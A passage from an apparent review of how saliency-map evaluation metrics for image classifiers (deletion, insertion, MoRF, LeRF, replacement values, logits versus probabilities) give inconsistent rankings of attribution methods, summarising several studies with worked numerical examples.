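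Alpha rose as more pixels were removed and was still rising at 100 pixels. Removing the first few pixels of a confidently classified image probably changes the output very little, so tiny differences determine the ranks. This would affect LeRF most, because it starts by removing the pixels that are supposed not to matter.

With random colours, alpha for MoRF fell by about half or more. Noise is one possible reason, because Tomsett and colleagues, unlike Samek and colleagues, don't describe repeating the random draws. But noise should lower every alpha, so it can't explain why random colours raised alpha for LeRF, and for $F$ when the edge detector was left out. Tomsett and colleagues found the increase for LeRF at 20 and 40 pixels hard to understand.

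### Correlations between methods and between metrics

Next, they checked whether the attribution methods scored well on the same images. Without the edge detector, the average correlation between two methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for the versions of MoRF and only 0.13 to 0.18 for $F$. The replacement value affected these correlations much less than it affected alpha.

For MoRF with random colours, the correlation between methods was at least 0.47, but alpha was no more than 0.13. The methods tended to do well on the same images, but the best method varied from image to image.

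The last check compared the metrics with each other, separately for each attribution method. In the table below, AOPC is calculated after 100 removals, using mean replacement unless otherwise noted. The second column shows the sign the correlation should have if both metrics measure fidelity.

| Metrics compared | Sign if they agree | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
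|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ and MoRF | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| $F$ and LeRF | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF and LeRF | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with random colours and MoRF with the mean | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

$F$ agreed only weakly with MoRF, and not at all for SHAP. Its correlations with LeRF were negative, which indicates mild agreement. Tomsett and colleagues cite these negative values as further evidence that the metrics measure different things, but only their small size supports that conclusion.

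MoRF and LeRF scores were positively correlated for all five methods, which is a real disagreement because it means that maps with good MoRF scores tended to have bad LeRF scores. The correlation was strongest for SHAP and gradient times input, the two methods that can give pixels negative scores. These methods put pixels with large estimated effects at both ends of the order, so MoRF and LeRF both start with pixels that are likely to affect the output strongly.

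Part of this correlation may come from the images rather than the maps. If the output for an image falls easily, AOPC will be high for that image in either removal order. Subtracting each image's score under random removal before calculating the correlation would show how much of it remains.

In the last row, the two metrics removed the same pixels in the same order and differed only in the replacement colour. The correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 mean that the two sets of ranks shared 32% to 59% of their variance. Changing the colour therefore reordered many of the images, even for a single attribution method.

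### How far do the results reach?

Tomsett and colleagues tested one model on one task. They say their results illustrate that saliency metrics can be unreliable, but are not a general statement about such metrics. One example shows that researchers cannot assume a metric is reliable, but it does not show how often metrics fail or how badly they perform on larger networks and images.

The experiment covered only metrics that remove pixels and record the output, so it did not test localisation error or the concentration score. Tomsett and colleagues also left out ROAR, which removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the result, because it takes a lot of computation and cannot score individual maps. The MoRF results are relevant to deletion, which is almost the same measurement, but only to the first tenth of the deletion curve.

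The experiment also could not isolate the causes of the inconsistency, because each score depends on the model, the attribution method and the metric. A poor score may mean that the map is wrong, or that the classifier responded arbitrarily to an altered picture unlike anything in its training data.

The wording of the conclusions has varied. In a September 2019 version, Tomsett and colleagues wrote that comparisons of attribution methods using such metrics "are flawed", but in the AAAI paper they warn only that the resulting rankings can be untrustworthy. *Inconsistency in Explanation Metrics*, a summary from DAIS ITA, the research programme behind the work, calls current metrics "highly unreliable" but puts the work at readiness level 1, based on "initial experiments".

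Some later accounts overstate these results. Sarpong and Commey cite the paper as showing that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. "Often" is too strong, because the experiment clearly showed this only for gradient times input, under MoRF with mean replacement and under LeRF. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) tested eight attribution methods with six models and four datasets and also found significant inconsistencies between MoRF and LeRF, so the conflict was not limited to the small network in the first test.

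## Do other datasets, models and metrics show the same inconsistency?

Gevaert and colleagues repeated several of these checks on many more datasets, methods and metrics. They first posted their results in 2022 and published the final version in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024. The original version compared 14 attribution methods, and the final one lists three more. They took 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets:

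- MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothes), which contain greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels
- CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), which contain colour images of 32 by 32 pixels
- ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365, which contain photographs that they used at 224 by 224 pixels.

They trained a small convolutional network on each of the greyscale datasets and used ResNets, a standard deeper design, for the others.

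They used 14 metrics. Deletion, insertion and IROF, which removes whole segments of an image instead of single pixels, each came in a MoRF and a LeRF version. Two "minimal subset" metrics count how many pixels an evaluator must remove or restore before the predicted class changes. Sensitivity-n, its segment version and infidelity compare the scores of altered pixels with the resulting change in output. The other three were impact coverage, the 2018 weight-randomisation test and max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

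### Agreement between images, metrics and datasets

Krippendorff's alpha was low for most metrics. It was usually highest on MNIST and FashionMNIST, but it did not keep falling as images grew, since it was not clearly higher on the 32-pixel datasets than on the large photographs. Insertion had a low alpha on almost every dataset. No fidelity metric usable on all eight datasets was consistently better than the rest.

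Impact coverage had the highest alpha. For this metric, the evaluator pastes a small pattern designed to change the network's answer onto the photograph, then measures how much the top-scored pixels overlap with the pattern. The right answer is nearly known, because the pattern caused the change. But Gevaert and colleagues point out that such patterns usually have strong contrast, so a method that only finds high-contrast regions could also score well.

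Most correlations between different metrics were low, as in the 2020 study. On the large photographs, methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, did better on some metrics, while methods that produce fine-grained maps, such as DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, did better on others.

Results also varied between datasets. On MNIST, most methods clearly beat a random map on nearly all metrics. On FashionMNIST, which has images of the same size and was tested with the same network design, Grad-CAM and its relatives, SmoothGrad and several other methods did much worse than the rest. Even on the 2018 sanity check, XRAI, a method that scores regions, passed the weight-randomisation test on MNIST but failed it on other datasets.

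### Did the replacement value stop mattering?

Two of the findings seem to contradict the 2020 study. The first concerns replacement values. The table shows how strongly scores from different versions of a metric correlated on ImageNet.

| Metric | Mean and blur | Mean and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, LeRF | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, MoRF | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
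| Insertion, LeRF | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| IROF, MoRF | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| IROF, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Gevaert and colleagues concluded that the versions are largely redundant and that researchers should choose one suitable replacement value instead of testing many. Alpha was also similar across versions, whereas in the 2020 study, using random colours cut alpha for MoRF by about half or more.

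Gevaert and colleagues calculated these correlations across images for each method separately and then averaged them, so two versions of a metric can correlate highly and still rank the methods differently. In the 2020 results, the same kind of correlation between the two MoRF versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.77, yet the best-scoring method differed between them.

The way they scored deletion may also have raised the correlations. Unlike AOPC, their formula averages the raw class scores, or logits, that remain after each removal. An image that starts with a logit of 20 will probably keep a higher average than one that starts at 10, whichever colour replaces the pixels. The two versions then agree partly because they start from the same logit, which does not depend on the map. Insertion starts from a canvas of replacement values, so its versions do not share a starting output, and it has the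 two lowest correlations in the table.

### Are MoRF and LeRF redundant?

The second apparent contradiction is that Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores, whereas the correlations in 2020 were positive, a sign that the two metrics disagreed. Gevaert and colleagues concluded that one of the two is enough.

The meaning of the negative sign depends on how they oriented the scores. By their formulas, a low score is good under MoRF and a high score is good under LeRF. If they correlated these scores directly, a negative value means that the two metrics agree. But if they first reversed one of them so that high was always good, it means that the metrics disagree, as in 2020. Their description of the calculation does not mention a reversal.

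The shared starting point gives some reason to suspect a reversal. An image with a high starting logit should keep a fairly high output under both removal orders. This would push the correlation upwards without a reversal, but make it strongly negative after one. Gevaert and colleagues have published their scores, so other researchers could check whether a reversal occurred.

The limit on removal is a less likely cause of either contradiction, because Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels and Tomsett and colleagues stopped at a similar level, about 10%. The dataset alone is also an unlikely cause, because the larger study included CIFAR-10 and found broadly similar patterns across datasets. The networks did differ, but neither team varied these choices one at a time.

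### The same images or the same methods?

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. Unlike Gevaert and colleagues, they used probabilities rather than logits and removed or inserted every pixel. Different versions of deletion and insertion still correlated at 0.78 to 0.97 in the comparisons they tabulated, so high correlations do not require logits or a limit on removal.

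They also tested ROAD, a form of deletion that estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. For each attribution method, deletion and ROAD scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.93 across images. Low is good for both, so the sign is not in doubt, and the two metrics look almost interchangeable. But their average scores for the ResNet-50 network, with ranks in brackets, tell a different story:

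| Attribution method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | ROAD (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 (1) | 0.134 (6) | 0.170 (2) |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 (2) | 0.129 (5) | 0.166 (1) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 (3) | 0.169 (7) | 0.201 (4) |
| TAME | 0.611 (4) | 0.176 (8) | 0.206 (5) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.603 (5) | 0.071 (2) | 0.199 (3) |
| Occlusion | 0.501 (6) | 0.088 (3) | 0.238 (6) |
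| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 (7) | 0.059 (1) | 0.292 (7) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 (8) | 0.101 (4) | 0.447 (8) |

(AdaSISE is a relative of RISE that builds its masks from the network's own feature maps, and TAME trains an extra component to produce the maps.)

The Spearman correlation between the deletion and ROAD rankings is −0.33. Integrated Gradients ranks first under deletion and seventh under ROAD. The insertion and deletion rankings are also negatively correlated, at −0.62, while the insertion and ROAD rankings are similar, with a correlation of 0.90. Vandersmissen and Oramas write that gradient methods do better on ROAD, but their table shows the reverse.

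The starting output is again the likely reason for the mismatch. Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the labelled class even when the network predicted another one, and ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images. On those images, the labelled class usually starts with a low probability, so both the deletion and ROAD scores stay low regardless of the map.

The same effect may explain why insertion and deletion correlated at −0.64 to −0.72 across images. Vandersmissen and Oramas say they first aligned the direction of opposing metrics, so the negative values mean that the two metrics disagreed. An image that starts with a low probability tends to get a bad insertion score and a good deletion score, which would produce such values even if the maps were equally good.

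In another experiment, they kept the metrics the same but blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which are normally made up of scattered points. SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.387 to 0.565, and its ROAD score improved from 0.447 to 0.185, moving it from last place to third. Its deletion score became slightly worse, at 0.109, while that of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.059 to 0.134. Blurring adds no information about the network, so these rankings depend heavily on how scattered a map's scores are.

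The pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object, was almost unrelated to the other metrics. Its correlations with them ranged from −0.30 to 0.09.

### Maps that should rank last

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, tested 14 metrics on nine real attribution methods and three dummy methods. One dummy gave every pixel a random score, another was a Sobel edge detector, and the third produced a smooth blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one network.

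They averaged each method's scores over the images before comparing metrics, so their correlations do show whether two metrics rank the methods alike. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. No two of the six fidelity metrics were significantly correlated in all three combinations of network and dataset.

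The replacement value mattered a great deal by this measure. They tried black, white and two kinds of random value on ImageNet. For pixel flipping (another name for deletion), tau between versions sometimes fell below 0.2. A tau of 0.2 means that two versions put only 60% of method pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of scattered pixels, was much more consistent, with tau above 0.85. This supports the 2020 finding that the replacement value can change the ranking, but some metrics are much less sensitive to it than others.

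None of the fidelity metrics consistently put all three dummies near the bottom:

- Pixel flipping and Selectivity gave the random map a good rank with ResNet-50.
- A monotonicity metric, which checks how steadily the class probability rises as pixels return in order of importance, ranked the central blob first on one dataset and last on the other.

The blob may be somewhat informative, since photographers often put the subject in the middle. A random map contains no information about the image, so if a metric ranks it above real methods, either the metric is measuring something other than fidelity or those methods are very poor.

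Dummies also did well on some metrics that are not meant to measure fidelity. The edge detector was among the best methods on the local Lipschitz estimate, which gives better scores to maps that change little between similar images. The blob did best on max-sensitivity because it never changes. That is the correct result for a measure of stability, but it shows why stability cannot be used as a measure of fidelity.

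### Testing metrics with small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, developed MetaQuantus, a test for metrics that doesn't require knowing the correct saliency maps. They first alter the image or the network's weights with noise too weak to change the predicted class, and check that a metric's scores and its ranking of methods stay the same. Then they add enough noise to change the prediction, and check that the scores get worse.

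One study tested ten metrics, two from each of five families. On ImageNet, it used three attribution methods to check how often each method kept its rank after weak noise was added to the images or the model's weights. Under eight of the metrics, methods kept their rank in 75% to 100% of cases. The rates were lower for the two fidelity metrics. Under pixel flipping, methods kept their rank in 71% of cases with noisy images and 72% with noisy weights. Under faithfulness correlation, in the version that removes random groups of pixels, the rates were only 34% and 33%. Randomly reshuffling three methods would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so faithfulness correlation did no better than chance. Some of this inconsistency may come from the random choice of groups, in which case more draws would help.

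A complexity metric, which measures how spread out a map is, passed only half of the test. Its rankings stayed the same after weak noise, but after strong noise it gave the new map a worse score in just 23% of cases with noisy images and 12% with noisy weights.

MetaQuantus combines four such results into an overall score between 0 and 1. Pixel flipping got 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48. These scores are useful for comparing metrics, but their distance from 1 means little, because one of the four parts is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 for a metric whose scores changed only at random. Hedström and colleagues warn that their test measures reliability, not validity. Pixel flipping scored higher than faithfulness correlation, even though Stassin and colleagues found that pixel flipping could rank a random map highly.

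### A benchmark with 7,560 combinations

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a still larger benchmark, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets, of which three contain images, three contain volumes (three-dimensional scans or shapes) and three contain point clouds. They used three networks for each dataset and 50 examples for each combination, which produced 378,000 scores.

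Occlusion's rank on images varied widely between metrics. Out of 17 methods, it ranked second by faithfulness correlation, third by region perturbation (a form of AOPC), 12th by insertion, 15th by deletion and 16th by pixel flipping. The standard deviation of its ranks across all 11 fidelity metrics is 5.1, compared with about 4.9 for ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17. The metrics also used different replacement values, such as black for pixel flipping and random values for region perturbation, so some of this spread may come from those values rather than the type of metric.

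Klein and colleagues found that related metrics agreed about some methods much more than others. For each method, they tested whether the metrics' ranks were less spread out than random ranks, using a threshold that random ranks would pass about 10% of the time. On images, occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) passed in only about 27% of cases. Other methods passed in a large majority of cases, including DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many reference pictures. A failed test does not prove that the ranks were random, because agreement is hard to detect with so few metrics.

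The amount of disagreement between metrics hardly depended on the dataset or the network. Klein and colleagues also found that rankings usually carried over between datasets of the same type, which seems to contradict Gevaert and colleagues. But Klein and colleagues used photographs, satellite pictures and retinal scans, all larger than MNIST digits, and they expect rankings to carry over only when the data are not too different. Gevaert and colleagues also saw fewer differences among their three datasets of large photographs. A ranking from ImageNet may therefore be a reasonable first guess for another set of large images, but a ranking from MNIST is a poor guide to large images.

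## Why does the way pixels are removed change which method wins?

The value that replaces a removed pixel can change which pixel matters more. Suppose a model takes two pixels and outputs $f = x_1 + 2x_2$. For a picture with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 5. If the evaluator replaces removed pixels with zero, removing the first pixel lowers the output by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 2, so the first matters more. If the evaluator instead replaces each pixel with its average over the dataset, and the averages are 2.5 and 0, removing the first pixel lowers the output by only 0.5. Removing the second still lowers it by 2, so the second now matters more.

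Both answers are valid. Replacing pixels with zero measures what each pixel adds compared with a black picture, while replacing them with their means measures what each adds compared with an average picture. The first pixel is bright, but it is nearly as bright in the average picture.

This difference is enough to change which attribution method wins. The gradient method scores the two pixels 1 and 2, so the evaluator removes the second pixel first. Gradient times input scores them 3 and 2, so the evaluator starts with the first pixel. The table shows the output before and after each removal and the deletion score, where lower is better.

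| Replacement values | Gradient times input: outputs | Deletion | Gradient: outputs | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5, 2, 0 | 2.25 | 5, 3, 0 | 2.75 |
| 2.5 and 0 | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 4.13 | 5, 3, 2.5 | 3.38 |

Gradient times input wins when removed pixels are set to zero, and the gradient method wins when they are set to the means. The model, the picture and the maps are the same in both rows. Averaging over more pictures like this one would make each result look more certain but would not resolve the disagreement.

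### The best method for a linear model

The same reasoning works for any linear model, $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-r_i)$, regardless of which other pixels have already been replaced. The earlier a pixel is replaced, the more steps have their output lowered by this amount. Replacing pixels in descending order of $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and restoring them in that order gives the highest insertion score.

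With zero as the replacement value, the best order is that of $w_i x_i$. Picard and colleagues proved that four attribution methods produce this order on a linear model: gradient times input, occlusion, RISE, and Integrated Gradients with a black reference picture. RISE is the least obvious case. If its masks keep each pixel half the time, the average output when pixel $i$ is visible is

$$b+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j w_j x_j + w_i x_i\Big).$$

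Only the last term differs between pixels, so RISE also ranks them by $w_i x_i$. The proof is missing a minus sign in the deletion formula, but the result is correct.

Their second result covers adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. They conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both give the weights $w_i$ on a linear model, now get the best deletion score. This proof has a sign error that does affect the result. The noise averages +½, so it raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average instead of lowering it. To keep the output low, the evaluator should alter the pixels with the smallest weights first, which is the reverse of the gradient order. In the two-pixel example, noise raises the output from 5 to 5.5 on average if it is added to the first pixel and to 6 if it is added to the second. The gradient method ranks the second pixel first. Plain gradients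 would be the best choice if the evaluator subtracted the same amount from every pixel.

Their main conclusion still holds after the correction. The best order depends on $w_i x_i$ when the evaluator sets pixels to zero and on $w_i$ alone when it adds noise, so the best map for one is usually not the best for the other.

On a linear model, Integrated Gradients with reference picture $r$ also gives exactly $w_i(x_i-r_i)$. It therefore gets the best possible score when its reference is the same fixed picture used to replace deleted pixels. On such a model, a deletion test with black pixels partly tests whether the attribution method also used black for "missing".

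The formula also implies that removing a pixel changes nothing if the pixel already equals its replacement value. A test that paints pixels black will therefore measure no effect from removing a black cat. For this reason, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, warn against using zero (black) as the replacement value on pictures with black backgrounds.

### Does it happen on real networks?

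Picard and colleagues first computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their full comparison for this model used 11 replacement values, from plain black to shuffled pixels, and about 14,000 saliency maps.

The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement value. The same happened on a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a list of "tokens". That test used nine replacement values and 6,000 maps.

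Wickstrøm and colleagues found a reversal with just two common replacement values. They scored three methods on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and low scores are good:

| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 (3rd) | 19.31 (1st) |
| Gradient | 20.23 (1st) | 22.96 (2nd) |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 (2nd) | 24.87 (3rd) |

(Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs.)

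They then tested how far someone could manipulate a comparison by choosing among settings that other researchers already use. They searched 18 combinations of three replacement values, three numbers of pixels per step, and normalised or unnormalised maps. On small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win, although the gradient method and Kernel SHAP won by only about 2%. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the gradient method stayed first even with settings chosen to favour the other two. Yet its average rank over all 18 combinations was the worst of the three, so its lead also depended on the settings.

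A more recent experiment seems at first to rank methods consistently. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tested three methods on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They subtracted each method's deletion score from its insertion score, so higher is better. One method was their own, Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores.

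| Replacement value | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Zero for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |

The order is the same in the first three rows, and Møller and colleagues call the ranking stable. But in the last row, which comes from their main comparison, Integrated Gradients ranks ahead of RISE. That row combines zero and blur, as papers that follow Petsiuk and colleagues usually do. Ra-NEM consistently ranks first, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because its training used the same three replacement values as the test.

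These results agree with the 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10, where replacing pixels with random colours instead of the mean changed which method won. The choice of replacement value does not always matter, but the only way to tell whether it matters in a particular comparison is to try several.

### Why insertion looks steadier than deletion

The insertion rankings barely changed across the 11 replacement values on ResNet-50 and were slightly less stable on the vision transformer. This is surprising because, on a linear model, insertion depends on the replacement value as much as deletion does.

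Picard and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to off-distribution images, which are altered images unlike any in the training data. They measured how unusual an image was by its distance from the nearest training image, comparing the network's internal representations instead of pixels. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images much closer to the training data.

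A map scores well on insertion if the first pixels it restores quickly turn an image of replacement values into something the network recognises. The same maps may do this well whatever replacement values are used. The ranking would then stay stable, but that wouldn't show that those maps have high fidelity. A compact map, for example, restores a whole eye or wheel at once. This fits Vandersmissen and Oramas's finding that blurring SmoothGrad's scattered maps greatly improved their insertion score.

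However, an almost blank canvas cannot be the whole explanation. LeRF uses the same images as insertion in reverse order, and in the 2020 experiment its ranking was also the same with both replacement values. This happened even though the experiment stopped after a tenth of the pixels, when most of the picture was still there.

### What does a network see in a hole?

A convolutional network has no way to mark a pixel as missing, so it processes a black square as part of the scene, whereas people see the square as a gap in the picture.

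Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". After random squares were blacked out, the network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions had little to do with the original class.

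The output therefore falls partly because the picture has lost evidence for the class and partly because removing pixels has added shapes that look like something else. In a removal metric, the whole drop improves the saliency map's score.

Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of the picture on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results. They removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, they compared four sets of maps: the network's own, those of an identical design with a different random start, those of a vision transformer, and random ones. The predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, so the test could not be used to distinguish the network's own maps from random ones.

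The maps may also be part of the problem, since LIME itself blacks out regions. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the resulting maps were hardly more similar to each other than random maps were. But the test worked on a vision transformer, which can skip the tokens for removed squares instead of having them painted black. The transformer's own maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by those of its twin, while random maps and those from ResNet-50 had little effect.

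### Why a blank image can get a confident class

Picard and colleagues also ran ResNet-50 on images made up only of replacement values. For some of these values, the model assigned a high probability to one class.

This happens because a standard classifier must divide a total probability of 1 among its classes and has no option for "nothing here". With 1,000 classes and equal logits, each class would get a probability of 0.1%. But if one logit is 8 higher than the other 999, which are all equal, its class gets $e^8/(e^8+999)$, or 75%. Ordinary training doesn't make the logits equal for a plain grey square, because the training set contains no such squares labelled "nothing".

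A deletion curve ends at the network's output for this blank image. If the network gives a black canvas a high probability of being a maze, deleting a picture of a maze will not bring that probability down, however good the saliency map is. All methods end at the same blank image, but they remove pixels in different orders, and the partly black images along the way may already look like mazes to the network.

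### Removing information or keeping the image natural

A good replacement value would remove all the information in a region and still leave an image that the network can process normally. Picard and colleagues measured the first property by the fall in the logits and the second by the distance from the training data. None of the existing replacement values did well on both. Those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data.

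The two aims conflict because a natural-looking image contains information. In the husky example from Picard and colleagues, a correct map marks the snow behind the dog, so the evaluator removes the snow first. If a generative model then fills the gap with new snow to match the surroundings, the classifier's output hardly changes and the correct map gets a bad score. Black pixels would remove the snow but could make the picture look unnatural.

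Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, corrected the score instead of the image. They trained a detector to output 1 for an unaltered image and 0 for a fully grey one, and multiplied the classifier's probability by this output at each step of deletion. They also used the detector to build RISE+, a modified version of RISE. With ResNet-50 on the Pascal VOC photographs, RISE beat RISE+ on ordinary deletion (0.187 to 0.212, where lower is better), but RISE+ beat RISE on corrected deletion (0.083 to 0.120). The winner also switched with VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

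The result shows that correcting for off-distribution images can reverse a ranking. It is poor evidence that RISE+ is better, because RISE+ and the corrected metric use the same detector. Other proposals include retraining, replacement images made for a particular network, and better estimates of the missing pixels, as in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022).

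### Single pixels or patches

Besides choosing a replacement value, an evaluator has to decide whether to remove scattered pixels or whole regions, which affects how much the altered image resembles a real one. Blacking out a 16 by 16 square creates 64 pixel edges between the black area and the picture, while blacking out 256 isolated pixels creates 1,024.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared six attribution methods with random removal. Three of the methods removed isolated pixels, as random removal does, and the other three removed adjacent pixels. Removing isolated pixels lowered the model's output partly by making the image unnatural, so a scattered saliency map can get a good deletion score without finding the important pixels.

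Removing regions can also cause problems when they follow the outlines of objects. Many methods divide the picture into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), removing the top-ranked superpixels from ImageNet photographs worked worse than removing random regions. The likely reason is that removing a superpixel leaves a hole in the shape of the object, whereas the random regions had smooth shapes that distorted that shape. Adding superpixels instead of removing them avoided the problem.

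*Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives a similar example for LIME. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel with any of eight simple replacement colours. Such failures can happen when the replacement colour is close to the original or when the shape of the replaced area reveals what was there.

Removing pixels in square patches avoids isolated dots and does not trace outlines, but if the patches are black, the network can still classify the image as a crossword puzzle, as it did with the flatworm photograph.

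### The number of steps and the stopping point

The evaluator must also decide how many pixels to remove between measurements. In the earlier example with four pixels, Map A won on deletion with a score of 0.30 to Map B's 0.40 when pixels were removed one at a time. Removing two at a time gives outputs of 1.00, 0.30 and 0 for Map A and 1.00, 0.25 and 0 for Map B. The scores become 0.40 for Map A and 0.375 for Map B, so Map B wins.

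Taking smaller steps solves this problem but requires more computation. With a fixed removal order and replacement value, larger steps skip some of the altered images but don't change the rest. If the output falls from 1 to 0 without rising, an area calculated from $n$ equal steps is off by at most $1/(2n)$, which is 0.25 for two steps and about 0.004 for 128.

Finer steps do not help with the choice of where to stop. After one removal in the four-pixel example, Map A is far ahead, with an output of 0.40 against 0.85. After two, Map B is slightly ahead. Recent papers stop at very different points:

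- *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) measures the output at 128 levels, up to the removal of 90% of the pixels. It removes the least relevant pixels first but still calls the test "deletion", so a high score is good.
- *Saliency-R1* (2026), which tests maps for a model that handles both images and text, reports the output after the removal of 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, most relevant first.

Stopping pixel removal early keeps the images closer to the training data, but it leaves most of the saliency map untested. In the 2020 experiment, the ranking of methods was also less consistent from image to image when Tomsett and colleagues stopped earlier.

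Wickstrøm and colleagues varied the number of pixels removed per step in their search, but in the settings that changed which method won, they did not separate its effect from the effects of the other choices.

### Logits or probabilities

Picard and colleagues measured deletion and insertion with the class logit, while *Poly-CAM* (2022) defines them with the class probability. Unlike the logit, the probability also depends on the evidence for the other classes.

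Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "dog" a logit of 8 and "cat" a logit of 3, so the probability of "dog" is 0.993. Removing a patch of fur lowers both logits by 2, so the difference between them stays at 5 and the probability does not change. Removing an ear lowers "dog" to 7 but raises "cat" to 5, and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.88. Removing the fur therefore lowers the "dog" logit more than removing the ear does, but only removing the ear lowers the probability.

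The output used to score a map should depend on what the map is meant to explain. A map of the evidence for "dog" should include the fur, but fur doesn't explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat", since cats have fur too. Scoring a map with the wrong output can therefore penalise a correct map.

*Saliency-R1* uses a third option, the logarithm of the probability. On this scale, a fall from 0.010 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 1.0 to 0.1, so changes that would hardly affect an ordinary deletion score can decide the result.

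### Negative scores

The proof by Picard and colleagues keeps the signs of the scores, so pixels that count against the class should be removed last. Many evaluators and some methods use absolute values instead, which puts strongly negative pixels among the first to be removed.

A model with a constant of 5 and three pixels that contribute 3, 1 and −4 when zero is the replacement value has an output of 5. If pixels are ranked by signed contribution, the removal order is 3, 1, −4, the outputs are 5, 2, 1 and 5, and the deletion score is 2.67. If they are ranked by absolute contribution, the order is −4, 3, 1, the outputs are 5, 9, 6 and 5, and the score is 6.67. Both orders come from the same correct map, but the absolute ranking measures how much each pixel affects the output in either direction.

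Methods that discard negative scores, such as Grad-CAM, can leave a large part of the picture tied at zero. The software must then break the ties by some rule, such as going from left to right, and under LeRF this rule determines which pixels it removes first.

### Normalisation

Researchers use "normalisation" for two operations. The first rescales a saliency map, for example so that its scores run from 0 to 1. This changes a deletion score only if it changes the order of the pixels, as taking absolute values can. It can also affect metrics that use the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

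The second operation rescales the final result. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) studies text classifiers, where the evaluator removes words instead of pixels. It compares two linear models with four inputs, which contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the first model's output and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the second's. Even with perfectly correct maps, AOPC under MoRF is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mainly on one input.

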